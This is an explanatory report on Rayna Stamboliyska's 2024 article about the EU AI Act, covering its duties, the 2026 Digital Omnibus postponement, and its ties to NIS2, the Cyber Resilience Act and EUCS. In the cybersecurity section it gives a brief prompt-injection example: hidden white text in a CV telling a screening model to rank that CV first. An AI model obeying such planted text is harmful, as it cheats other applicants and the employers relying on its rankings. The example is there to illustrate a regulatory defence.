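# Rayna Stamboliyska on the EU AI Act and its implementation

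## Who Rayna Stamboliyska is and what the AI Act requires

Rayna Stamboliyska is a cybersecurity and EU digital policy adviser, the founder of the consultancy RS Strategy, and an author who writes in French and English. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on some others, and has a separate chapter for the large models that many products run on. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last in August 2028.

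Stamboliyska's one direct discussion of the Act is in an article for corporate leaders, published on 6 June 2024, eight weeks before the Act entered into force. *Five Key Achievements in EU Digital Policy* (Stamboliyska, 2024) appeared on the blog of Sysdig, a cloud security company, and covers five measures from the EU's 2019–2024 term. The other four all concern cybersecurity: the NIS2 directive, the Cyber Resilience Act, a certification scheme for cloud services and a European competence centre. The AI Act gets two paragraphs, two bullet points and a link to a post by Sysdig's chief technology officer. Stamboliyska calls it "the visionary" of the five and suggests that firms can turn all these rules to competitive advantage.

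With so little text to go on, the author's career matters more than it usually would.

### Background and roles

Stamboliyska came to policy from the natural sciences. The biography for her French-language talk, *La face cachée d'Internet*, mentions a thesis in genetics and bioinformatics, followed by a turn to internet governance. The talk shares its title ("The hidden face of the Internet") with her 2017 book for the publisher Larousse, whose subtitle lists hackers, the dark web, Tor, Anonymous, WikiLeaks and bitcoin. Bortzmeyer (2017) begins a review of the book, also titled *La face cachée d'Internet*, by conceding that its rather loud cover might make readers expect another sensational book about cyber villains. She has also written a programming manual, *Practical D3.js*.

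Annales des Mines' *Biographies des auteurs* (September 2023), the fullest dated account of her roles, describes her as founder and chief executive of RS Strategy, which advises entrepreneurs and small and medium-sized firms, and as a teacher at Sciences Po Paris. At ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, she was an independent expert and rapporteur for a working group on emerging and future threats. At Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank on digital policy, she co-led the research committee on the governance and geopolitics of technology. She was also on the board of the Women4Cyber foundation, an outside expert for Interpol's Innovation Centre, and a "Digital EU Ambassador" for the European Commission. An undated page from a software company, Puppet's *Rayna Stamboliyska*, lists much the same roles in English. Some of these roles may have ended since 2023.

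Stamboliyska advises firms on EU digital rules, so she has a commercial interest in firms taking those rules seriously. Sysdig, which sells security tools, has the same interest, and three of the article's five entries end with a link to Sysdig's own guides or posts. Her ambassador role also ties her to the institution that proposed the AI Act and now enforces part of it. These ties don't make her wrong, and people who work with regulation for a living often know it best. But an article hostile to the Act would be surprising from someone in her position.

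### Publications and appearances since 2021

Most of the public record on Rayna Stamboliyska concerns cybersecurity. Women's Media Center, which keeps a directory of women experts for journalists, names AI among her specialities, but the interviews it lists cover topics like data protection, contact-tracing apps and hacking. Her own site has a partial list of similar press and television appearances. In *La cyberdéfense à l'Est*, on a French podcast about central and eastern Europe, Boisdron and Piégais talked with her about the January 2022 cyberattacks on Ukrainian government sites. Her longest text of the period is an article in *La souveraineté numérique* (2023), a special issue of Annales des Mines on digital sovereignty.

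| Date | Language | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | French | ARTE, *28 Minutes* (television) | Internet outages and the vulnerability of connected societies |
| 2021 | English | *SC Magazine* (press) | New cyber rules to expect on vulnerabilities |
| Undated, after January 2021 | French | *Le Parisien* (press) | How social networks helped to identify the US Capitol rioters |
| Undated, 2022 or later | French | *À l'Est, du nouveau !*, episode 16 (podcast) | Cyber defence in central and eastern Europe |
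| September 2023 | French | *Enjeux numériques* no. 23, Annales des Mines (article) | How China, Russia, the United States and the EU approach cyber risk |
| 6 June 2024 | English | Sysdig blog (article) | Five EU digital policy measures, including the AI Act |
| Undated | French | ZDNet.fr, "50 shades of Internet" (column) | Cybersecurity |
| Undated | French | *Rayna's Monthly Letter* (newsletter) | Her appearances and shorter writings |

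Only the Sysdig article in this record discusses the AI Act, and no item in the record is dated 2025 or 2026. The newsletter, which she describes as a collection of writings that never became a full published piece, may well contain more.

In the 2023 article, the nearest thing to a companion piece, Stamboliyska compares the "cyber postures" of four powers, meaning how each prevents, absorbs and responds to digital threats, and treats each posture as reflecting that power's worldview. She argues that China, Russia and the United States act more and more pre-emptively, while the EU hesitates over offensive operations and relies instead on regulation, a European "third way" that increasingly affects technology producers outside Europe. Her examples are the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the Cyber Resilience Act. She does not mention the AI Act, which was still under negotiation, although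 near the start she includes ChatGPT among technologies that could upset the balance of power as the nuclear bomb once did. The article is decent evidence that by 2023 she regarded EU regulation as an instrument of geopolitics, but little evidence of her view of the AI Act's particular rules.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

Kaminski (2026) explains in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the law is based on Europe's product safety regime. Under that regime, a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements, documents the result and may then sell it across the EU. The AI Act applies the same method to software and covers harms to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

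Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. In an example from the European Commission's guidance on the Act, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that screens applicants with it is the deployer. Providers outside the EU must also comply if they put a system on the EU market. The Act does not cover research and prototyping before release, or systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission notes that the Act adds no new duties for most AI systems.

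A short list of uses is illegal outright:

- manipulating people through subliminal techniques or exploiting their vulnerabilities
- social scoring, by public or private bodies
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime solely from a profile
- scraping facial images from the internet or CCTV, without a specific target, to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
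- inferring race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data
- real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public places by police, with narrow exceptions such as the search for a missing person

In 2026 legislators added to the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment, summarises the addition as a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.

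High-risk AI systems are legal but subject to strict duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as AI-based medical software, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Classification depends on the system's purpose rather than its technique, so a language model that carries no new duties when used to sort holiday photographs would carry many if used to sort job applicants.

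Before selling the CV-screening tool, its developer must manage its risks, test it with sufficiently representative data, document how it works, make its operation traceable, design it so that a person can oversee it, and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer then carries out a conformity assessment (an independent body must do this for some types of system) and registers the tool in a public EU database. After the sale, the developer still needs a quality management system and must report serious incidents, and the tool needs a new assessment if it changes substantially.

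The bank has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, assign a competent person to oversee it, and tell applicants that an AI system is helping to decide about them. If the decision has legal effects, a rejected applicant may ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in it. Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. A bank would have to do this for a credit-scoring system, but being a bank does not by itself require it to do so for the CV tool.

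Transparency duties cover other cases, such as chatbots and deepfakes. They are meant to prevent deception by letting people know when they are dealing with a machine or when a picture or recording is artificial.

### General-purpose models

Product safety law regulates products based on their purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many systems. Their providers must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

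Because the most advanced models may pose what the Act calls systemic risks, their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission's examples of such risks include help with chemical or biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A provider can ask the Commission to lift this presumption for a model that is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

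Few of the smaller firms that RS Strategy advises will train a model of this size, so this chapter affects them mostly indirectly. Many will build on such a model and then depend on its provider's documentation to meet their own obligations.

### Enforcement and fines

National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Article 70 required each member state to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that not all had done so a week before the deadline. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

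In an analysis summarised by The EU AI Act Newsletter, Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School singles out three powers that the AI Office gained over model providers in August 2026. The Office can demand technical documentation and training data summaries (Article 91), commission independent evaluations with access to the model (Article 92), and require a provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). These powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Article 101).

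Article 99 sets the maximum fines for everyone else. In the Act as adopted in 2024 they are:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited use
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. For running a banned system, a firm with €10 million in turnover would face at most €700,000, while a company with €10 billion would face up to €700 million.

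### The timetable in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026 under the 2024 text. The technical standards that tell providers how to meet those duties were late, and the Commission concluded that companies and authorities needed more time. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline.

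According to Leaseurope, the trade body for European leasing companies, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Annex I). Both dates are fixed. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date did not change, except for provisions with their own dates.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
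| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the original list of prohibited uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General application; Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI, in operation |
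| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems |

The Omnibus also simplifies documentation for smaller firms and widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. As the table shows, a company that trains a large model has had duties since August 2025, and a regulator has been able to fine it since August 2026. The developer of the CV-screening tool and the bank that uses it have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

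## The case that complying with the AI Act can benefit European firms

Stamboliyska wrote her June 2024 article for executives before any of the Act's duties applied to them, and she encouraged them to see an opportunity. She writes that responding strategically to the five measures can "enhance your competitive edge in the digital marketplace". She makes this claim about all five together, and her two paragraphs on the AI Act support it less than one might expect.

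### What the article claims about the Act

She gives each measure a nickname. NIS2 is "The Heavy-Weight", and the Cyber Resilience Act is "The Double-Faced" because it may improve security but also keep some products off the market. She never explains why the AI Act is "The Visionary", but she comes closest when she calls it a landmark and the "first-ever binding framework on AI". "First-ever" is a little too strong, because China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. The European Commission makes the safer claim that the Act is the first *comprehensive* AI law.

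Stamboliyska again uses the words "competitive edge" in the AI Act passage, this time for what AI can give European businesses. She writes that the technology can also improve services and optimise production, and she presents the Act as the EU's way of making the most of that potential. The Act is meant to provide a trustworthy framework that supports jobs, helps to build competitive "AI made in Europe" and influences global standards. Stamboliyska reports these as the EU's aims. She doesn't predict that the Act will achieve them or explain how complying would give a firm an advantage over one that doesn't comply.

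Stamboliyska writes that the Act binds both the providers and the "users" of any system in use in the EU, "regardless of their location". "Users" is the term from the Commission's 2021 draft; the final law calls them deployers, as she does in a later bullet point. Her claim is right in substance for providers, but location matters for deployers. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, covers deployers in the EU, but covers those elsewhere only if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

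Suppose a recruitment agency in Singapore runs a CV-screening tool on its own servers. It has no duties under the Act if it only screens applicants for local jobs, even if many European banks use the same tool. But it does have duties if it ranks applicants for a bank in Frankfurt and sends the ranking there, even though the system never ran in Europe. Lawmakers included outputs so that EU companies could not escape the Act by contracting the work out to a foreign firm. Read literally, Stamboliyska's sentence is wrong in both cases. That is a small slip in an overview for executives, but a company outside the EU shouldn't rely on the sentence.

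Stamboliyska is right that the Act sorts systems by risk and that compliance has to be tailored accordingly. She doesn't mention that most AI systems carry no new duties, which is what many executives would most like to hear. She also leaves out general-purpose models, and there is no known statement by her about them.

Stamboliyska also names no drawback to the AI Act, though its maximum fines are the highest of the three binding laws in the article. She does name drawbacks to the other two. She calls the Cyber Resilience Act's notification procedure "heavy-handed" and expects the law to cause friction between security teams and the rest of the business. She also warns that a company's leaders may be personally exposed if it falls short of NIS2.

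### A sentence Sysdig had already published

Stamboliyska writes that adhering to the Act "involves more than mere compliance", particularly for cybersecurity teams, and is about "embracing a culture of transparency, responsibility, and continuous risk assessment". This is probably not a personal view, since Sysdig's blog had published almost the same sentence five weeks earlier, on 30 April 2024, in *How Businesses Can Comply with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Douglas, 2024). Stamboliyska moves the phrase about cybersecurity teams and adds that the framework "prioritises respecting fundamental rights and freedoms".

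Her other bullet point also overlaps with Douglas's, as both say the Act targets many entities, "including AI system providers, importers, distributors, and deployers". She may have borrowed from the earlier post, an editor may have added the lines for consistency, or both writers may have worked from the same company text. The article does use a corporate "we" in places, as in its offer of a guide that "we have elaborated". Douglas follows the sentence with advice to audit AI systems and set up governance, and closes by inviting readers to a conference where Sysdig would present its AI security product.

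Stamboliyska presumably agrees with the sentence, since she put her name to it, but it is Sysdig's house message rather than her distinctive philosophy of AI regulation. The addition about fundamental rights is better evidence of her own emphasis, if she wrote it. The sentence is also slightly misleading about the law. The Act requires risk management throughout the life of a high-risk system, so continuous risk assessment is mere compliance for the provider of such a system, though it is optional for a firm whose AI sorts holiday photographs.

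She has continued to write for the company. *Navigating the Future* (Stamboliyska, 2024) looked ahead to the EU's cybersecurity rules for 2024–2029, and Sysdig dates another of her posts, *Guidance for compliance with NIS2, DORA, & other regulations*, to April 2026.

### How compliance could pay

Compliance can give firms the promised competitive edge only if customers or markets reward it. Stamboliyska describes two ways this could happen, though in her entries on other measures. Products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act carry the CE mark, which helps buyers choose. Customers may also require a cloud security certificate in their tenders, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice.

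Complying with the AI Act could help firms win customers. High-risk systems must carry the CE marking, and a bank choosing between two CV-screening tools has good reason to prefer the one with proper documentation, because the bank has duties of its own and can't oversee a tool it doesn't understand. Well-prepared sellers see this need for documentation as a selling point, though sellers of copycat products see it as a burden.

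The EU's own argument concerns the market as a whole. The European Commission reasons that the risks of some AI systems create legal uncertainty, which may slow adoption, and that more customers will buy if rules settle the uncertainty. The Act's preamble, in the Journal officiel de l'Union européenne, adds that uniform duties prevent national differences from obstructing trade within the EU. For a small firm that wants to sell in several member states, complying with one demanding law may well be cheaper than complying with a different, milder law in each.

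These are decent arguments for having the Act, but most of the benefits would go to everyone who sells AI in Europe. The Act also applies to American and Chinese providers in the EU market, so compliance is more a condition of entry than an advantage. A European firm gains on its rivals only if it complies sooner, more cheaply or more convincingly than they do. It might do so because it knows EU law and is close to its regulators, but a large foreign company can spread the cost over far more sales.

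If other countries adopted similar rules, European firms would have a head start abroad because they would already have done the compliance work. This hope rests on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread because multinational companies prefer to follow one standard everywhere or because foreign governments copy them. French-language experts have treated it as an open question whether the Act will spread this way. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, stresses that the Act binds organisations across the global value chain, and asks in the subtitle whether it is on the way to becoming a world standard for trustworthy AI. Ifri (2025), the French institute of international relations, poses much the same question in a chapter on the "balkanisation" of AI governance, alongside a discussion of threatened regulation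 in the United States. If governance does fragment, European exporters' compliance work may be of little use outside Europe.

Bernard (2025) comes closest to Stamboliyska's optimism. The subtitle of *AI is law* calls law the shield and lance of a European AI. But Bernard also describes the difficulties companies face in applying the rules, and recommends that lawmakers simplify some of those rules. This version of the case seems more defensible than one in which a good attitude to compliance is enough to bring the benefits.

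### What compliance might cost

The lawyer Etienne Drouard makes the opposing case in Renaissance Numérique's *Politique numérique de l'UE* (2024), a note on the EU's digital laws as a whole. Drouard accepts that each law had a legitimate purpose, but objects that the EU kept starting new laws before it had finished the practical work on the previous ones, which left companies unsure which rules applied to them and which regulator was in charge.

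Drouard expects years of uncertainty about the AI Act. Each member state picks its own regulator, whose powers may conflict with those of the authorities for data protection, competition or consumer protection. Drouard also expected the Act and a planned law on civil liability for AI to become clear only after many rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has since withdrawn the liability proposal, which removes one unknown but also means the EU loses the common rules it would have brought.

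Drouard's sharpest point concerns competition. Some of the largest AI companies have held back services from regions where they find the legal risk too high. Drouard asks what it implies for a European company if Europe frightens even these firms. Heavy fines don't necessarily help smaller rivals. A dominant firm can survive a fine or find a way around the rule, while its European competitors can't afford the same legal expertise and take fright. On this view, the Act could give an advantage to the companies that many Europeans hoped it would restrain.

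The note lists Stamboliyska as one of five contributors. Drouard is the only named author, and the note does not say who contributed what, so its criticisms cannot be attributed to her. Still, five months after the Sysdig article she was involved in a paper that dwells on the burden of EU digital law, and she presumably knew the argument well. That argument centres on small firms, the kind her consultancy advises.

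Renaissance Numérique reports that a company with 50 employees could spend between €216,000 and €319,000 on compliance to put a single AI product on the market. This estimate, the only hard number in the note, comes from a 2021 study that the Commission ordered for its impact assessment of the Act. It works out at roughly €4,300 to €6,400 per employee, a serious sum for a firm of that size.

But the number needs careful handling. The note gives it in a footnote, without the assumptions behind it, and at least three of them matter:

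- **The type of product.** A bill of this size makes sense only for a high-risk system. It is not the price of using AI, or even of selling it.
- **The firm's starting point.** A maker of medical devices already runs a quality management system under existing law and can build on it. A software start-up may have to create one from nothing. Much of that work is also done once, and a second product would cost less than the first.
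- **The version of the law.** The study dates from 2021 and priced a draft. Legislators changed the text a good deal before adopting it in 2024, and the 2026 amendment simplified documentation for smaller firms.

So the range is best read as a rough early estimate for a small provider of a high-risk system. It has little bearing on the bank that only uses the CV-screening tool.

For a developer with €10 million in annual turnover, the estimate comes to between 2.2% and 3.2% of one year's sales. The maximum fine for a firm of this size that breaches the high-risk duties is 3% of turnover, or €300,000. A small firm that considered only the fine might therefore see little reason to comply. A stronger reason to comply is that authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market. For such a firm, the main commercial benefit of compliance is being allowed to sell at all, rather than gaining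 an edge over competitors.

### The campaign for a pause

In 2025 chief executives took up a dispute that think tanks had been having. *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More* (Jahangir, 2025) describes reports in June that the Commission was considering a delay because of pressure from industry, trouble with the technical standards and objections from the US government. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU rules put Europe's AI ambitions at risk.

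The list of signatories is awkward for the optimistic case because it includes Mistral, one of the clearest examples of "AI made in Europe". American objections were to be expected, and Euronews' *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (2025) reported that both Big Tech and the Trump administration accused the rules of stifling innovation. But Mistral's leaders would hardly have asked to postpone the Act if they had expected it to give them an edge over American rivals. Still, companies nearly always prefer to delay costs, and the signatories asked for time and simpler rules rather than repeal.

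They got part of what they wanted when the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* considers the postponement, further support for small firms, and the complexity of the standards those firms would have to follow.

In 2024 Stamboliyska told corporate leaders that the EU's "steadfast commitment" to digital transformation should reassure them about the direction of policy. That direction has held up fairly well, since the high-risk duties survived, but the deadline for meeting them was delayed. A provider that was ready by the original deadline of August 2026 had already paid for its compliance work when it learned, in the final weeks, that its competitors could wait another sixteen months. Unless its customers already value the documentation, that provider has so far been worse off for preparing early.

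There is little evidence about whether customers value compliance, though this is the most important open question. Nobody can yet measure the full cost of the high-risk duties either, because no firm has had to meet them. The first figures will come from providers such as the developer of the CV-screening tool, once they have to comply and their customers can choose between them. For now, a small firm could reasonably ask its largest customers whether they would pay more, or sign sooner, for a system that already meets the Act.

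## How the AI Act fits with EU cybersecurity law, standards and certification

A CV-screening tool that meets the AI Act may still be illegal to sell in the EU, because software must also meet EU cybersecurity rules. Stamboliyska's June 2024 article on a security company's blog covers the Act alongside four cybersecurity measures. She groups them because all five come from the same EU term and executives have to respond to them, not because software must meet both sets of rules. Her entry on the AI Act connects it to cybersecurity only in general terms, saying that each new technology brings new risks but the security profession "must proactively address a handful of constants".

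Stamboliyska groups the AI Act with the other measures but cites no provision that links them. Several provisions do, so her grouping is more sensible than her article shows.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 regulates organisations whose failure would hurt many people, such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. They must manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents. Stamboliyska says the directive covers more than 160,000 organisations and expects the increase to challenge member states. She rightly warns about leaders' liability, since Article 20 requires management to approve and oversee the security measures. She also advises firms to build security partnerships with their suppliers. NIS2 also affects many companies outside its scope, because a hospital that must secure its supply chain will question its software suppliers closely.

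In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments that would ease compliance for 28,700 companies, according to its *Cybersecurity Act* page. That is about 18% of Stamboliyska's total. Taylor Wessing's *Five key takeaways* describes another part of the proposal, a certificate of an organisation's "cyber posture". Authorities would not be able to impose further audits for any requirement the certificate covers.

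The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products. The label "double-faced" seems fair, but Stamboliyska gets two details wrong, and both errors make the law look harsher than it is.

She writes that manufacturers must provide updates for at least five years "after the end of life". On that reading, a company that retired a product in 2030 would have to patch it until 2035. The European Union (2024) instead set a support period that covers the product's working life and lasts at least five years, or the product's expected time in use if that is shorter.

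She also writes that no product or service in scope may reach the market with "known vulnerabilities". The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), bans only known *exploitable* vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use in practice. The difference matters a lot to developers because a ban on all known vulnerabilities would stop many large programs from shipping. Most include components with some published flaw, often in a function that the program never calls. The law also covers products and any remote processing they depend on, not online services in general.

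Unlike the others, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, which Stamboliyska calls "The Facilitator", places no duties on companies. It pools money and expertise for research and training, with a focus on small firms and start-ups. She suggests it could support the implementation of NIS2 and the CRA, and tells readers to watch for its funding calls.

### The legal links the article leaves out

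The main link is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life cycle (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The article also covers attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data, tampering with a pre-trained component, or crafting an input that makes the model err. For example, a job applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV instructing a language model to rank that CV first, which encryption and passwords would not prevent.

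A high-risk system that is also a product under the CRA has to satisfy both laws. Under the European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), which is part of the CRA, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it and the manufacturer's processes meet the CRA's. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also show that the product provides the protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. This rule reduces paperwork more than engineering work, since a company that ignored the white-text trick could not honestly sign the declaration. The company must still prove accuracy and robustness separately.

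In 2026 legislators copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3). The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that the purpose was to make the link more visible without changing it. Stamboliyska's omission of the rule from a short overview is understandable if companies were likely to miss it, especially as the CRA was not yet law. The copied rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, but the duty it makes easier to meet does not yet apply to anyone.

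Under Article 42(2), a high-risk system can also be presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, as far as the certificate covers those requirements. In practice, few such certificates are available. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* counts only one scheme formally adopted since 2019, the Common Criteria scheme for technology products, and Taylor Wessing reports that it took 57 months. EUCS would not fill the gap by itself, because it would certify cloud services, and a certificate for the servers doesn't show that the AI system running on them can resist a manipulated CV.

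### A hospital buys a ranking tool

Suppose a software company with 80 employees sells a large hospital a program that ranks job applicants and runs on the hospital's own servers. The company is the provider under the AI Act and the manufacturer under the CRA. The hospital is the deployer under the AI Act, and NIS2 covers it as a healthcare provider. The program is high-risk because employment is one of the Annex III fields, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. Being used in a hospital does not by itself make the program a medical device.

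| Party | Law | Main duties | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | CRA (reporting) | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Company | AI Act | Manage risks, check data, document and log, allow human oversight, meet Article 15, assess conformity, register the tool | 2 December 2027 |
| Company | CRA (other duties) | Design securely, ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities, provide security updates | 11 December 2027 |
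| Hospital | NIS2 | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers; report significant incidents | Start of the national law (EU deadline: 17 October 2024) |
| Hospital | AI Act | Follow the instructions, assign human oversight, keep logs, inform applicants, assess the impact on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |

The hospital must do the fundamental rights assessment because it provides a public service. It has no duties under the CRA as a user. The company's two main deadlines are nine days apart, so it can reasonably run a single compliance project. It can also carry out the conformity assessment itself, and for a tool like this, the AI Act procedure also covers the CRA's cybersecurity requirements.

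Suppose that in 2028 someone exploits a flaw in the program and alters the rankings. The company has 24 hours to send an early warning under the CRA, and the hospital has the same time to send its own under NIS2 if the incident is significant. If the altered rankings discriminated against some applicants, the company may also have to report a serious incident under the AI Act, normally within 15 days. Stamboliyska calls the CRA's procedure "heavy-handed", but that description fits the three laws together better than the CRA alone.

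The dates in the table assume a new product. If the company sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the product without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may matter if the hospital is public. The exemption gives the company a reason to leave the design alone, even though the CRA pushes it to keep updating its software. A routine security patch is unlikely to count as a significant change, but retraining the ranking model might.

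### Standards that are not ready

Article 15 does not define an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and an 80-person company will struggle to work one out. Harmonised standards are supposed to help. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a technical text, experts draft it, and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the law. It may use another method, but then it has to show that it complies. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI site, describes technical standards as the cornerstone of compliance with the Act.

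*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) explains that a joint committee of two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is doing the formal standards work. The draft closest to Article 15 is iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity for AI systems. It covers the AI-specific attacks and gives the company objective criteria for deciding whether a given defence is good enough.

But the standards are late. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter reported that they had slipped from August 2025 to 2026. In DIGITAL SME's *Joint Letter*, smaller technology firms told the Commission that most of the AI standards would not be ready when the duties for high-risk systems began, and asked it to delay enforcement. The European Union accepted the point in the Omnibus, whose preamble says that delays with the standards and the national authorities made the burden heavier than expected.

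Postponement has given the drafters more time, but the new deadlines apply whether or not the standards are finished. The Commission's original proposal would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators instead chose fixed dates and told the Commission to have the support in place "in due time". Fixed dates help companies plan, but leave them with the risk that the support will be late again. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, only three months before the company in the example would have to start monitoring.

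Stamboliyska is not known to have commented on these standards or on the enforcement of the AI Act. Her firmest judgements appear in her June 2024 article, in the entry on the cloud certification scheme, another delayed technical text.

### The dispute over cloud certification

If the company ran its ranking tool online instead of installing it, the hospital would have to trust a cloud provider with its applicants' data. EUCS would give the hospital a common way to check that provider's security. ENISA published a draft of the scheme in December 2020. Stamboliyska calls what followed "a cautionary tale", in which a three-year deadlock over sovereignty distracted from the security requirements.

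The dispute was over strict rules on where a provider has its headquarters and runs its operations, which would have barred non-European companies from the highest level of certification. Stamboliyska lists France, Italy and Spain as the main supporters of such rules, and eight countries, including the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and Sweden, as opponents. Although the scheme is voluntary, she points out that NIS2 lets governments and the Commission require certified cloud services. A company shut out of the top level could therefore lose whole markets.

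Supporters of the rules have a better case than the word "sovereignty" might suggest. A technical audit tests whether outsiders can break in, but it does little to show whether a foreign government could order the provider to hand over data. US law can reach data that American companies hold abroad. The top level is meant for the most sensitive uses, so a certificate that ignored this danger could mislead the customers who most need protection. Encryption only partly solves the problem, since a tool that ranks applicants generally needs access to their unencrypted CVs. A foreign government could also pressure a provider to cut off service. Eurosmart's *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*, which sets out the industry association's position, uses similar arguments to support a "High+" level with non-technical requirements.

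Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers strengthens the argument. IAPP's *The EU's proposed CADA* reports that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to roughly 15% in 2022 and has stayed flat since.

But the same figure also supports the other side. If European providers have only 15% of the market, a rule that reserves the top level for them could leave hospitals with fewer services and higher prices. It would also exclude a foreign provider however good its security was. There is also a constitutional objection that excluding American companies is a choice about trade and foreign policy, which elected legislators should make openly rather than leave to a technical scheme. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) notes that EU certification schemes address only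 technical risks. The constitutional objection seems the strongest, because it holds even if the supporters are right about the danger.

The deadlock continued after the article appeared, and a vote on EUCS by national experts, due twelve days later, had already come off the agenda, as Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* reported. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act under which certification would rely on technical criteria alone, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Other legislation, including a Cloud and AI Development Act, would deal with sovereignty. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* says that EUCS "will resume" on that basis.

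The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. Member states would have to assess sovereignty risks when they buy cloud services for critical public functions, with four levels of sensitivity, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The earlier dispute has continued over this proposal. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, reports support from several EU stakeholders and complaints of discrimination, mostly from outside the EU. Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, raise the opposite objection, that the rules would probably preserve the status quo.

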